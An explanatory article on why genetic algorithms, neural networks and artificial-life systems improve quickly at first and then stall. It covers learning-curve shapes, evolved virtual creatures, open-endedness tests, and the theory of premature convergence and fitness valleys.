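# Fast early gains followed by a stall in genetic algorithms and neural networks

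## What the claim says and how learning curves are read

Evolutionary algorithms and neural networks are learning systems, programs that get better at a task through trial and correction, without a programmer writing down every rule. An evolutionary algorithm breeds a population of candidate solutions in a process loosely based on natural selection. A neural network is a large formula containing many numbers, which a training procedure adjusts slightly, again and again, to reduce errors. Researchers in both fields have long reported large improvements early in a run, then small ones, then apparently none.

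*Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) states the claim most bluntly. The essay compares evolutionary algorithms with life on Earth, which has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Most evolutionary algorithms, it says, run for perhaps a couple of days before they either converge on a solution or get stuck, and even the most sophisticated ones "run out of steam pretty fast". Stanley and his colleagues argue that this happens because the search space has little new left to find, as when a population of simulated robots has already explored every part of a maze.

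In *The Boundedness Illusion* (2018), Wiser, Dolson and colleagues describe the pattern as "rapid change early followed by stagnation". They report that computational systems often seem to behave this way, but argue that researchers are too quick to conclude that such a system has reached its endpoint. In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012), Bengio describes neural network training that "saturates", meaning that observable progress stops even though the network keeps receiving new examples.

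These claims differ in what stops. Stanley and his co-authors write about invention, Wiser's group about fitness (the score by which an evolutionary algorithm selects which candidates reproduce), and Bengio about error. A population could keep gaining fitness for a long time by refining one old invention, so evidence for one kind of stop is not automatically evidence for another.

### One generation and one gradient step

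The genetic algorithm, first described by John Holland in the 1960s, is the best-known evolutionary algorithm. It starts from a population of random strings, often of zeros and ones, that each encode a possible solution. A string might encode the dimensions of a bridge or the connection strengths of a small neural network.

In each generation, the program first scores every string with the fitness function. In the version from David Goldberg's textbook, which the teaching page *A Simple Genetic Algorithm* summarises, selection then works like a biased roulette wheel on which fitter strings have larger slices. If four strings have fitness 10, 5, 3 and 2, the best has a 50% chance of being selected on each spin and the worst has a 10% chance. The program then recombines the selected strings in pairs. For example, cutting 110010 and 001111 in the middle and swapping the tails gives 110111 and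 001010. Finally, mutation flips an occasional symbol at random, which can bring back symbols that the population has lost. The new strings replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats.

A neural network has no population. It has one set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and a loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

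θ ← θ − αg

Here θ is the weights, g is the gradient, and α is the learning rate, a small constant. In practice, the program estimates g from a few examples at a time, so each step takes little computation but is somewhat noisy.

Gradient descent produces fast early gains followed by tiny ones even on a simple loss with no obstacles. For example, suppose a single weight θ starts at 0, with loss (θ − 3)² and a learning rate α of 0.1. The gradient is −6, so the first step moves the weight to 0.6 and reduces the loss from 9 to 5.76. The second step reduces it to about 3.69. Each step multiplies the loss by 0.64, so the first step removes 3.24 and the tenth removes about 0.06.

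In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and receives a numerical reward instead of the right answer. The reward sometimes comes long after the action that led to it. Training makes the actions that brought more reward more likely.

### Learning curves and their formulas

A learning curve plots performance against a resource such as examples, training steps, generations or hours. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reserve the term for performance on unseen data as the training set grows and use "training curve" for performance as optimisation proceeds, but note that many researchers say "learning curve" for both. The looser usage is fine if the writer names the resource, because the curve's shape can depend on it. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, points out that in the textbook form of reinforcement learning, the error falls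 exponentially with the number of computing iterations but only as a power law with the number of real trials.

Researchers often plot the best result a search has found up to each point. This best-so-far curve can never fall, even if the current population gets worse. Zhou (2025), in *Stagnation in Evolutionary Algorithms*, defines stagnation as the best solution found so far staying the same over time. He also gives a short proof that a quantity that never gets worse and has a bound must converge. Every best-so-far curve on a bounded score therefore flattens eventually, whether the search is good or bad, and the value where it settles need not be the best available.

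Papers on this subject mostly use four families of curve. The power law has two rows in the table because it behaves differently for a falling error and a rising score.

| Family | Formula | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | s(t) = A − (A − s₀)e^(−γt) | A |
| Power law, falling error | e(n) = an^(−b) + c | c, which may be zero |
| Power law, rising score | w(t) = (bt + 1)^a, with a > 0 | none |
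| Rectangular hyperbola | w(t) = at/(t + b) + 1 | a + 1 |
| Sigmoid in log time | S(t) = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β) | S_max |

The letters a and b mean different things in different rows. The asymptote is the value that the fitted curve approaches but never passes. It is a property of the formula, and the system itself may not have such a limit.

An exponential closes the same fraction of the remaining gap in every unit of time, so going from 90% to 99% of the total gain takes as long as reaching 90% did. A hyperbola is far slower near the end, reaching half its total gain at time b, 90% at 9b and 99% at 99b. A falling power law with no offset cuts the error by the same factor each time the resource doubles. A rising power law also slows down, but it has no ceiling.

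The sigmoid in the table comes from ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents worked for 12 hours at each of 134 tasks. S_max is the fitted ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the curve reaches half that ceiling, and β is the steepness. The curve is S-shaped when time is plotted on a logarithmic axis. With β = 1 the formula is a hyperbola starting from zero, and for β of 1 or less the curve has no slow start on an ordinary time axis. The logistic curve, s(t) = A/(1 + e^(−γ(t − m))), is S-shaped on an ordinary time axis, with its midpoint at time m.

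Goodness of fit is a poor guide to which family of curves is right. On the 100-point scale of *EdgeBench*, the sigmoid had a typical error of 0.390 points, and three other saturating curves had errors between 0.398 and 0.404. Only a straight line in log time was clearly worse, at 0.717. Viering and Loog survey several decades of such comparisons and find no family that always fits best. Many of the studies favour a power law with an offset, but in one comparison on 121 datasets an exponential fitted best in 64 cases and the offset power law in 13. A formula that rises without limit, however, must eventually fail on a score that cannot pass 100%. Novikov derives the shape mainly from how often different situations come up, which would make it weak evidence about the learner.

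### What the axis and the score can hide

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a learner gets half of them right after one hour and 8 percentage points more each time the hours double. The numbers are made up, and the last column assumes that success on one step is independent of success on the others.

| Hours | Steps right | Points gained per hour since the row above | Chance of all 20 steps right |
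|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 58% | 8 | 0.002% |
| 4 | 66% | 4 | 0.02% |
| 8 | 74% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 82% | 1 | 1.9% |
| 32 | 90% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 64 | 98% | 0.25 | 67% |

On a linear time axis, this learner improves quickly and then seems to stall, because the second half of the plot contains a single gain of 8 points spread over 32 hours. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of time takes up the same width, the same numbers form a straight line. Viering and Loog recommend considering logarithmic axes because linear ones can mask small but real gains. But a logarithmic axis can also make a run look better than it is. It fits the last 32 hours into a sixth of the plot, so a run that had stopped improving at hour 32 would show only a short flat tail. Anyone who pays for computing by the hour also has good reason to care that each 8-point gain costs twice as much as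 the one before.

In the final column, which uses an all-or-nothing score, the same learner seems to achieve almost nothing for 16 hours and then improve rapidly. Novikov notes that pass/fail scoring can turn an exponential curve into a logistic one, and cites earlier work on one language model in which a sudden jump in ability was largely an artefact of a threshold score. A stall at zero on such a score is therefore weak evidence that the learner's underlying ability is not improving.

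Averaging has a similar effect. Individual learning curves in *EdgeBench* include long plateaus, abrupt breakthroughs and regressions, but the average over all 134 tasks is smooth enough that the sigmoid explains at least 99.7% of its variance for every model. Averaging can also produce a plateau that no individual learner had, when the learners improve at different times.

### Four things that look like a stall

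A learning curve may flatten because the task is finished, as when it reaches 20 steps out of 20. It is harder to show that a curve has reached a limit when it flattens below a perfect score. Wiser and colleagues accept that a computer world with finitely many possible organisms must contain a fittest one, but a population might need orders of magnitude longer than any experiment to reach it, in which case this limit does not explain the flat curve. For a neural network, noise in the data can leave an error that no learner could remove, and a particular design may be unable to reduce its error even to that level. Training settings can also limit progress. In the simplest theoretical case, with a constant learning rate, noisy gradient estimates keep the average loss above its minimum by an amount proportional to that rate.

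The gains may also keep shrinking without ever ending. If the score rises as a power law with exponent 0.3, each late doubling of time still multiplies it by about 1.23, however long the run has lasted. A slowdown alone is therefore not evidence of a limit, which is the first objection that Wiser's group raises. Their second is that a curve that looks flat over one interval may be part of a steep rise over a longer one.

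A plateau, in the strict sense, is a stall that ends. William Bryan and Noble Harter reported plateaus in the 1890s among people learning telegraphic code. By Novikov's account, they found stretches with no outward gain while the learners moved from handling letters to handling words, and later from words to phrases. Populations of evolving programs can do something similar. In Wiser's Avida experiment, descendants of some populations passed the ceiling that a fitted hyperbola had implied. Nobody can identify a plateau while it lasts, because a stall counts as one only if improvement later resumes.

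Finally, the search may be stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. Genetic algorithms characteristically get stuck this way through premature convergence. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) explains that a few strings in the random starting population often score far above the rest. They take over within a few generations, the other strings' genes disappear, and the population stays at or near that level. More mutation restores some variety, but it also breaks good strings, so a rate that is too high makes performance level off too.

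A flat best-so-far curve does not prove that any of this has happened. Zhou objects that researchers in evolutionary computation define a local optimum by a long enough run of generations without improvement, when the mathematical definition concerns the solution's neighbours, not the algorithm. He ran six algorithms on three purpose-built functions, let them go up to 1,000 generations without improvement, and measured the slope where they stopped. The slope is zero at a smooth local optimum, but the slopes he measured were enormous. His point about the definition is right, but the experiment is weaker than it looks because the functions oscillate so finely. On the first function, the slope can be about two million at a point one millionth away from a minimum, and the best algorithm's average slope was 2.6 million. Some of these searches may therefore have stopped very close to a local optimum.

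Neural networks raise the same problem. Bengio uses the term "effective local minima" because progress can become so slow that an observer cannot distinguish it from random hovering around a true minimum. The training method may cause the stall, and a more powerful method might escape it.

So in practice people wait and then guess. *ROAR* (2026) tests how good the guess is for AI-driven research systems, in which AI models search for better solutions round after round. Suppose each round had the same independent chance p of an improvement. After k failures in a row, p is at most about 3/k with 95% confidence, and at that upper bound a further k/3 rounds would bring an improvement 63% of the time. In practice, they typically brought one less than 15% of the time, and around 4% of the time after longer stalls. Falling short of 63% is not that surprising, since it is an upper bound. The decline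 is more informative because the waiting window grows in proportion to the stall, so the chance of improvement per round must have dropped faster than the stalls lengthened. Waiting after a long stall therefore rarely helps, at least over windows of this length, but these rates don't show why, since a search that has already found the best solution also never improves again.

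## Reports of evolved creatures and artificial worlds that stopped improving

Some of the best-known stalls come from artificial life, a field that studies life and evolution by building lifelike systems, mostly in software. In 1994 Karl Sims, a graphics researcher at the computer company Thinking Machines, evolved creatures that swam, walked, jumped and followed a light in a simulated physical world. Two decades later, researchers who had built on his work complained that nobody had clearly surpassed it.

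### How Sims's creatures evolved

Each creature was a set of rigid blocks connected by joints. Its genotype, the description it inherited, was a graph of nodes and arrows. Each node specified a block's size, joint type and maximum number of repeats, and each arrow specified the position, angle and scale of the next block. Two arrows to a leg node produced two copies of the leg, and an arrow from a node back to itself produced a chain of segments such as a tail. A mutation to the leg node therefore changed every leg.

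Each node also contained a smaller graph, which became the control circuit of that block. Sensors measured joint angles, contact with surfaces and the direction of a light. Simple processing units combined these signals using functions such as sums, thresholds, memory and oscillators, and the results drove the joints like muscles. Each copy of a block had its own circuit, so a creature with four flippers also had four similar paddling circuits.

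A run typically started with 300 creatures built from random graphs. The program simulated each creature for perhaps 10 seconds, scored it on a simple measure such as swimming speed, and kept the best fifth. The survivors' offspring replaced the rest. Of these offspring, 40% were mutated copies of one parent, and the others combined two parents' graphs. Runs lasted 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor machine.

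Some swimmers paddled or wagged a tail, and others wound through the water like snakes. On land, some creatures crawled like inchworms and others rocked themselves forward by waving an appendage. Separate runs often produced completely different solutions, although creatures within one run tended to become alike.

Sims inspected the best creatures from many runs and published pictures of a selection, but no fitness curves for these tasks, so his results are not evidence that a run stalls after 100 generations. Later researchers complained about a stall in the field over years of research.

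### Two decades of successors

*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (Taylor and Massey, 2001) describes rebuilding Sims's system on ordinary PCs. Taylor and Massey found it remarkable how little work anyone had published on replicating or extending his results, and suggested that the computing power and physics programming required had put people off. Their remark was about the lack of attempts and was not a finding that complexity had failed to rise. Counting body segments would not have settled whether it had, because Taylor and Massey limited their creatures to between 4 and 10 parts, depending on the run, and Sims had also discarded any creature above a set size.

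Taylor and Massey did find that single runs got stuck. When the score was the distance a swimmer covered, some early creatures gave one push and coasted to a halt. This beat most of the randomly generated competitors, so the one-push swimmers took over, and in many cases no easy series of mutations led from there to repeated strokes. Giving more weight to speed late in the test, as Sims had done, helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often. Taylor and Massey suspected that longer tests would have helped in some cases, which would mean the stall was partly caused by the scoring.

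Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013) were the first in this line of work to explicitly assess complexity, in *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*. They defined behavioural complexity as the number of distinguishable behaviours a creature has. By this measure, most of Sims's creatures scored one and his light-followers perhaps four. By 2013, 19 years after Sims's work, several groups had matched the light-followers but none had clearly exceeded them.

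Lessin and colleagues then roughly doubled the record by evolving ten skills in a set order. A creature first evolved to move forward, then to turn left, turn right, face a light and approach it, which matched the old limit. It went on to strike the ground, attack a target, turn away, retreat, and choose between attacking and retreating. The program locked each skill once it had evolved, so that later mutations could not damage it and later skills could switch it on as a unit. The result shows that evolved creatures can exceed the old limit, but people chose the ten steps. It is also hard to say how much each part of the method contributed, because the paper follows one creature and has no comparison run without the set order.

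Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2016), in *On the Difficulty of Co-Optimizing Morphology and Control in Evolved Virtual Creatures*, called the field "suspiciously stagnant" and looked for the cause in how individual evolutionary runs progressed. In an earlier experiment they cite, evolution had nearly stopped producing new bodies by generation 125, when the best creature's body already resembled the final one at generation 1,386. Fitness still more than doubled between those generations, from 5.07 to 11.15, mostly through changes to the controller.

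Cheney and colleagues reproduced the pattern with soft robots made from a 7 × 7 × 7 grid of cells, in 30 runs of 5,000 generations. On average, the final body appeared at generation 558 and the best controller at generation 2,926. Freezing the body at generation 25 or later, and letting only the controller evolve, made no statistically significant difference to final fitness. Freezing the controller instead significantly reduced it, at least for freezes up to generation 100.

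However, only the top two of the ten best runs had bodies that changed after generation 1,000, which suggests that better bodies existed but were hard to reach. A test with 30 runs could also have missed a modest benefit from late body changes, since the lowest p-value for the later body freezes was 0.06, just short of significance.

Their explanation is that a controller works only through a particular body, so a mutation that changes the body also changes the effect of every command the controller sends. Even a promising new shape usually moves badly at first, and selection removes it. In early trials, giving controllers time to adapt before judging a new body improved the search, and Cheney later tested this remedy properly. The finding depends on where the line between body and controller is drawn. When the researchers reduced the muscles to two fixed types, the gap disappeared, and the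 last improvements to body and control came at generations 665 and 795. But they point out that the choice between two types of muscle is arguably part of the body's design.

### Tierra, Avida and Geb

Sims told his program what to reward, but other researchers built worlds with no task, hoping that competition among the inhabitants would keep producing new kinds. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, the inhabitants were short computer programs that copied themselves in a shared memory. Random errors altered the copies, and the system deleted the oldest programs when space ran out.

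Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, describe parasites that had lost almost half their code and reproduced by running a neighbour's copying routine. Hosts became immune, and some made parasites copy the host instead. Other programs shrank to little more than a quarter of the ancestor's length or copied several bytes per loop. By 2000, researchers had reported no new phenomena for several years and generally expected little more unless someone altered the system.

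Channon and Damper argue that Tierra's impressive early results were very close to its starting program. Ray's original program located its own parts by searching for four-bit markers. Changing one bit of the marker at the start of the copying routine made it identical to the marker for the end of the program. The program then copied only the part before that marker, and its shortened offspring became parasites that searched for the missing routine and found a neighbour's. A one-bit change elsewhere made a host that resisted these parasites and exploited them, so two bit-flips are enough to reproduce Tierra's most striking ecology. A more complex program would need many more markers, and longer ones, which random changes would rarely match. This plausibly explains both the fast start and the stall, but Channon and Damper worked it out from the program's code and did not test it by running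 a modified Tierra.

Avida, which Tierra inspired, had by their account produced nothing significantly more impressive than Tierra had by 2000. That judgment came before Richard Lenski and others used Avida to study how complex features evolve, and before much longer Avida runs.

Channon's own world, Geb, replaced program code with neural networks, which tolerate small changes better. Its organisms lived on a grid, usually 20 × 20 squares, and could reproduce, kill, turn and move forward. For the first 10,000 to 20,000 time steps, simple strategies dominated, such as always advancing and killing. In every run, these then gave way to a species whose members turned in tight circles while fighting and mating, and used signals from their neighbours to keep moving. Later, "rebels" evolved that turned to face the circling organisms and attacked them. Population counts suggested that more species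 followed, but Channon and Damper could say little about them except that they were different.

### Measuring whether evolution continues

In the early 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed activity statistics as a way to answer this question without relying on an observer's impressions. The researcher first chooses a component to track, such as a gene. A component that exists at time t has an activity a(t) equal to the number of time steps for which it has existed so far, and its activity falls to zero if it disappears. The main statistics are:

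- diversity D(t), the number of components that exist now;
- total activity A(t), the sum of their activities, and mean activity A(t)/D(t);
- new activity, the contribution of components that have only recently lasted long enough to look useful.

Some components last by luck, so the researcher also runs a "shadow" population that has the same number of births and deaths but in which selection is random. Evolution counts as unbounded if new activity stays positive and either diversity or mean activity keeps growing.

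In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon reported that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test. By his account, only Earth's biosphere had passed before, based on fossil evidence. Of his 20 runs, the one he describes in detail lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. Diversity stayed bounded because the world could hold at most 400 organisms, but mean activity kept rising and new activity stayed positive. Three runs went wrong because the population effectively died out in two and a harmful mutation took over in the third. "Unbounded" can only mean that the curve was still rising when the run ended. It might have flattened in a longer run, just as a flat curve might have started rising again.

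Channon himself then criticised the test. When diversity is bounded, one component that survives for ever is enough to make mean activity grow without limit. Suppose a world always has 50 genes, of which 49 are soon replaced and one never dies. The surviving gene alone adds 20,000 to the mean every million steps. He proposed using the median instead, and regularly resetting the shadow to match the real population, because the two drift apart. In *Improving and still passing the ALife test*, Channon reported that Geb passed a revised version too. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), he reported that it was the only system to have done so.

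People who watched these worlds were still disappointed. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that Geb passed the test, but say anyone could see that all such systems were "still a far cry from nature". Creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster, but little else of interest was obvious. The test's statistics measure whether useful components keep appearing and lasting, but do not distinguish a small adjustment to circling behaviour from something as novel as flight. The test result and the disappointment could therefore both be right.

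In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran a world of simple predators 20 times for two million steps each. Raw total activity seemed unbounded in 8 runs, bounded in 4 and unclear in 8. After they applied a correction using a regularly reset shadow, total and median activity were bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity was zero most of the time. They classified the curves by eye and tracked only genes, which here meant single values such as a speed of 3, so tracking species might give a different result. Still, they wrote that, as of March 2026, no artificial life system seemed to have matched the open-endedness of Earth's biosphere.

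The conclusions about evolved creatures date from 2013 and 2016. They describe the methods and computers of those years, and are not evidence about what researchers can evolve now.

### How selection shapes these reports

Striking results are more likely to be published, and with evolved creatures this selection starts during the experiments. Taylor and Massey often checked a run after a few generations and continued it only if interesting or unusual creatures seemed to be evolving, so a run that would have started dull and improved later had little chance of appearing in their results. Stopping runs when they seem to have stopped improving also produces a set of runs that all appear to end in stalls.

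Cheney and colleagues found little published on failed attempts to evolve body and controller together, which they attributed partly to a bias against negative results. They relied partly on informal conversations with colleagues who acknowledged the lack of progress, so there may have been more failures than the literature shows. But few groups had seriously tried to extend Sims's work by 2001, so the lack of progress up to then is weak evidence of a barrier. Lack of effort was a less convincing explanation by 2013, when Lessin and colleagues could cite a long list of successors, although many of those had other aims, such as flying creatures or designs that people could build as real robots.

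Deciding what counts as progress also takes human judgement. One earlier researcher had evolved creatures that fought each other, but Lessin's group classed the fighting as following a target with damage added. Stanley and colleagues suggest that innovation may be partly subjective, since gears on a bicycle are impressive only to people who need to climb hills. Geb's makers could have missed a new behaviour because its later networks were too complicated for them to understand.

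### A missing ingredient, or too little time and measurement

Channon and Damper blame the fitness function. They argue that selection by a fixed score can only favour what the programmer specified, so anything truly new has to come from interactions among the organisms. They also think that the genetic code has to tolerate mutation. Geb's makers designed it to meet both conditions, but still concluded that its fixed list of actions restricted what could evolve. Soros and Stanley took a similar approach in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (2014). They observed that no theory had yet listed the essential conditions, and looked for them in an artificial world of their own. This approach is hard to refute, because when a world that meets every proposed condition stalls, one can always suppose that another is missing.

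In *What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?*, Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria accept the general view that something is missing, but say that the vagueness of the goal has held researchers back. They propose measuring the specific obstacles to continued innovation, which would at least turn a disappointing run into a testable claim about its cause. Wiser's group argues separately that many runs have been too short.

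Running these systems longer seems to raise fitness more reliably than it produces new designs. In the creature experiments, fitness kept rising long after the bodies had settled, but thousands of further generations rarely produced a new kind of body. Ray also tried more space, running a version of Tierra across a computer network, but it had produced no encouraging results by 2000. Lessin's group made the one clear advance on Sims's creatures by changing the method, supplying intermediate goals and protecting each skill once a creature had learned it.

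## Theory of evolutionary search: why later improvements take longer

Some slowing would happen even if nothing evolved. Suppose a program generates solutions at random, learns nothing from them, and remembers only the best. Ignoring ties, each of the first n trials is equally likely to be the highest, so the nth trial sets a new record with probability 1/n. The expected number of new bests in n trials is therefore

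1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

A million trials produce about 14.4 new bests on average, and about 7.5 of them come in the first thousand. *Breaking records in the evolutionary race* explains that the timing of new bests doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed.

The waits between improvements become very long. A blind search that has run for n trials has an even chance of finding no new best in the next n, so after a million trials it is as likely as not to go another million without improving. New bests arrive at a rate of about one per 2.7-fold increase in trials. *Breaking records in the evolutionary race* reports that the biologists Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin once arrived at one per doubling, which would give about 20 in a million trials. That estimate is too high because some waits are much longer than the typical one. In *Records in a changing world*, the rate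 of new records settles at a constant level if the population grows exponentially.

In blind search, the size of the gains and whether they level off depend on how the scores are distributed. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best after n trials is n/(n + 1), a hyperbola that approaches 1. If high scores instead become exponentially rarer, the expected best rises by about the same amount each time the number of trials doubles, and it has no ceiling.

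### Climbing with nothing in the way

Evolution differs from blind search because offspring resemble their parents, so each improvement starts from the last one. Progress still slows, as OneMax, the simplest standard test problem, shows. A solution is a string of n bits, and its fitness is the number of ones. A hill climber with a population of one flips a random bit at each step and keeps the change if fitness rises. If k bits are still zero, it picks one of them with probability k/n, so the next improvement takes n/k steps on average.

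With n = 100 and 50 wrong bits, the first correction takes 2 steps on average and the last takes 100. The first 45 corrections together take about 222 steps, and the last 5 take about 228. The climber slows down because more and more of its flips land on bits that are already right, not because it meets an obstacle or changes how it searches.

The same reasoning gives the average curve. A wrong bit stays wrong until the climber picks it, so the probability that it is still wrong after t steps is (1 − 1/n)^t. The expected number of wrong bits is 50 × 0.99^t, which is 18 after 100 steps, 6.7 after 200 and 2.5 after 300. This exponential curve levels off because the task is nearly finished.

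Theorists used to calculate mainly how long an algorithm needs to reach the optimum. Thomas Jansen and Christine Zarges introduced fixed-budget analysis, which estimates how good the best solution found will be after a given number of steps. According to *Improved Fixed-Budget Results via Drift Analysis* (2020), they derived results for OneMax and other problems from the expected progress per step. The early results covered only budgets shorter than the expected time to the optimum, but He, Jansen and Zarges extended fixed-budget analysis to any number of steps in *Unlimited Budget Analysis of Randomised Search Heuristics Performance* (2019). *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020) instead estimates how long a search needs to reach a given score.

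The two measures can rank algorithms quite differently. *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis* (2018) compares the one-bit climber with an algorithm that chooses its step to maximise expected progress. After the same number of steps, the second algorithm is about 13% closer to the optimum, but on long strings its total running time is only negligibly shorter. Because the distance shrinks exponentially, being 13% closer is equivalent to a head start of about 0.14n steps. On a 100-bit string, that is 14 steps out of a climb of about 450.

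On some problems, progress doesn't slow. LeadingOnes, another standard test, counts only the ones before the first zero. Only flipping that zero improves the score, so the chance of an improvement stays at 1/n. Each improvement adds about two points on average, because the bits after the corrected zero are still random and some are already ones. The curve is roughly a straight line, but with n = 100 reaching the maximum takes about 5,000 steps, more than ten times as long as on OneMax, so a curve that flattens early doesn't necessarily mean the problem is hard.

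### Local optima and valleys

On OneMax, a change that helps one string helps every string that lacks it. In most real problems, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the solution, which can create local optima. The NK model, which Kauffman developed with colleagues in the late 1980s, lets researchers adjust the strength of this dependence. Each of a string's N bits contributes a random value that depends on its own state and the states of K other bits. Fitness is the average of these contributions. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) treats the model as a special case of a network of interacting genes.

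When K = 0, each bit has a best state regardless of the others, so the landscape has one peak and climbing it resembles solving OneMax. When K = N − 1, changing one bit replaces every bit's contribution, so neighbouring strings have unrelated fitness. The probability that a string scores higher than all N of its neighbours, making it a local optimum, is then 1/(N + 1), or about one string in 101 for N = 100.

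A climber on such a landscape stops after about ln N moves, because each move to a randomly chosen better neighbour roughly halves the fraction of strings that are better still. For N = 100 that is around five moves, whereas a OneMax climber would make 50. A typical local optimum scores about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for an average string and about 0.8 for the best. Fitness rises quickly for a few steps and then stays flat, and separate runs end at different levels.

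A population can still escape a local optimum through a mutation that changes several bits at once. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1999) analyzes the waiting time for this escape on a deliberately simple landscape. One "peak" string has fitness σ, every other string has fitness 1, and a "portal" to better solutions lies w mutations away from the peak. The whole population starts on the peak, and the run ends when any member finds the portal.

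In a population of 250 with a mutation rate of 0.005 per bit, the chance that one offspring makes all w changes at once is roughly 0.005^w. If that were the only way across the fitness valley, the wait would be about 160 generations for w = 2, 32,000 for w = 3 and 6.4 million for w = 4. In practice, some mutants survive in the valley long enough to mutate again, which shortens the wait. But they have few descendants, and most of their lineages die out quickly.

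Earlier researchers had applied to evolution a physics formula for a particle crossing an energy barrier, in which the wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield found that when a population has to cross a fitness valley, a stretch of less fit genotypes on the way to a higher peak, the wait grows roughly exponentially with the valley's width and much more slowly with its depth. This is because a single line of descendants can cross by chance without the rest of the population. Their formula matched simulation results averaged over 250 runs each, as long as the peak's advantage was large enough to hold the population there. They left out recombination, which can change the result completely.

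One example is the test problem Jump, which is OneMax with a band of very low fitness just before the optimum. The search reaches strings with k wrong bits and must then correct all k at once. Foxabbott's *Diversity Is All You Need (To Converge)* summarises a proof that an algorithm with a single parent and no recombination needs on the order of n^k evaluations on strings of n bits. If each bit flips with probability 1/n, the last jump takes about 2.7 million attempts for n = 100 and k = 3.

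Suppose two parents each have three wrong bits, in different places. A child that takes each bit from a random parent gets the right version at all six positions with probability 1/64. If both parents have the same wrong bits, recombination can't correct any of them. The number of attempts the search needs to cross the valley, whether dozens or millions, may therefore depend on how much variety the population still has.

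### Premature convergence as a race

Selection removes that variety quickly. The takeover time is how long selection alone needs to fill a population with copies of its best member. Suppose the program repeatedly picks two members at random and replaces another member with a copy of the fitter one. Günter Rudolph showed (as summarised by Foxabbott) that a version of this scheme takes n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) replacements on average in a population of n. For n = 1,000 that is about 7,500 replacements, or 7.5 generations of 1,000 replacements each. Picking the best of three instead of two reduces the total to 5,000 replacements.

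Premature convergence happens when takeover finishes before the search finds something better. Suppose a useful new combination takes an average of 75 generations to appear in a varied population of 1,000. If takeover takes 7.5 generations, the chance of finding the combination in time is about 10%. Doubling the population to 2,000 doubles the number of attempts per generation but extends takeover only to about 8.2 generations, so the chance rises to about 20%. Two separate runs with 1,000 members each would do almost as well, at 18%. These figures are made up, but they illustrate why preventing premature convergence with a larger population takes a lot of computation.

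In *ALPS*, Hornby (2006) makes the same objection to larger populations. He adds that methods that only preserve existing variety are limited to the starting population's basins of attraction, the regions from which it can climb to particular peaks. He proposed regularly adding new random individuals and protecting them from older competitors. Extra mutation also slows the search by damaging good strings. If each of a string's n bits flips with probability c/n, a single-parent search solves OneMax in about (e^c/c) n ln n steps, so an average of three flips per offspring makes the search about 2.5 times slower than an average of one.

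However, low variety alone does not show that a population has converged prematurely. Froese and Spier (2008) argue in *Convergence and Crossover* that populations usually become genetically similar within the first few generations, and that random drift can cause this even without selection. The similar individuals then keep evolving together, through changes that raise fitness or leave it the same. If variety collapses at generation 10 and progress stops at generation 500, the collapse may have had little to do with the stall.

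Zhou distinguishes stagnation of the best score, convergence of the population, and optimality of the point it reaches, which researchers often treat as the same thing. In his simplest model, each of two individuals moves a fraction α of the way towards the other at every step. With α = 0.25, individuals at 0 and 10 move to 2.5 and 7.5, then to 3.75 and 6.25, and eventually converge to 5. This rule doesn't use the fitness function, so the point they converge to need not be an optimum.

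Zhou also claims that stagnation helps a population converge. If one individual stays still, the other converges on it for any α below 2, whereas two moving individuals converge only if α is below 1. Stagnation therefore allows convergence over a wider range of α, but doesn't necessarily make it faster. At α = 0.25, the gap between two individuals halves at each step if both move, but shrinks by only a quarter if one stays still.

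Rudolph also proved that a genetic algorithm will find the global optimum with probability 1 if it always keeps its best solution and mutation can turn any string into any other. This result sets no time limit, so an algorithm that needs 10^30 generations to cross a valley still satisfies the theorem, even though an observer would reasonably call that algorithm stuck.

### Long flat stretches without a local optimum

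A population can also stall where there is no fitness valley to cross. Royal Road functions divide a string into blocks and award one point for each block that is all ones. A block with seven of its eight bits right scores nothing, so most changes to an unfinished block are neutral, meaning they leave fitness the same. When a mutation completes a block in one string, that string's descendants take over the population and average fitness jumps. Fitness then stays flat until another block is complete.

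Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998) call the flat stretches epochs and trace them to the finite size of the population. An infinite population would always include some strings with the next block complete, so average fitness would rise without a wait. A population of a few hundred usually has no such strings. Their theory predicted the fitness level of each epoch accurately but predicted the epochs' durations less accurately.

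The epochs tend to get longer, as the waits on OneMax do, because each completed block leaves one fewer way to improve. If every unfinished block has the same chance of completion, the last of eight blocks takes on average eight times as long as the first, and 37% of the total time.

Block length also matters. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* reports 500 runs per setting on the Royal Staircase, a related problem that awards points only for blocks completed in order. A string of four ten-bit blocks took 190,000 evaluations on average, while a longer string of ten five-bit blocks took 120,000. The population sizes and mutation rates also differed, so the comparison is rough. The standard deviations were 40% to 55% of the averages, so two runs with identical settings could easily differ by a factor of two.

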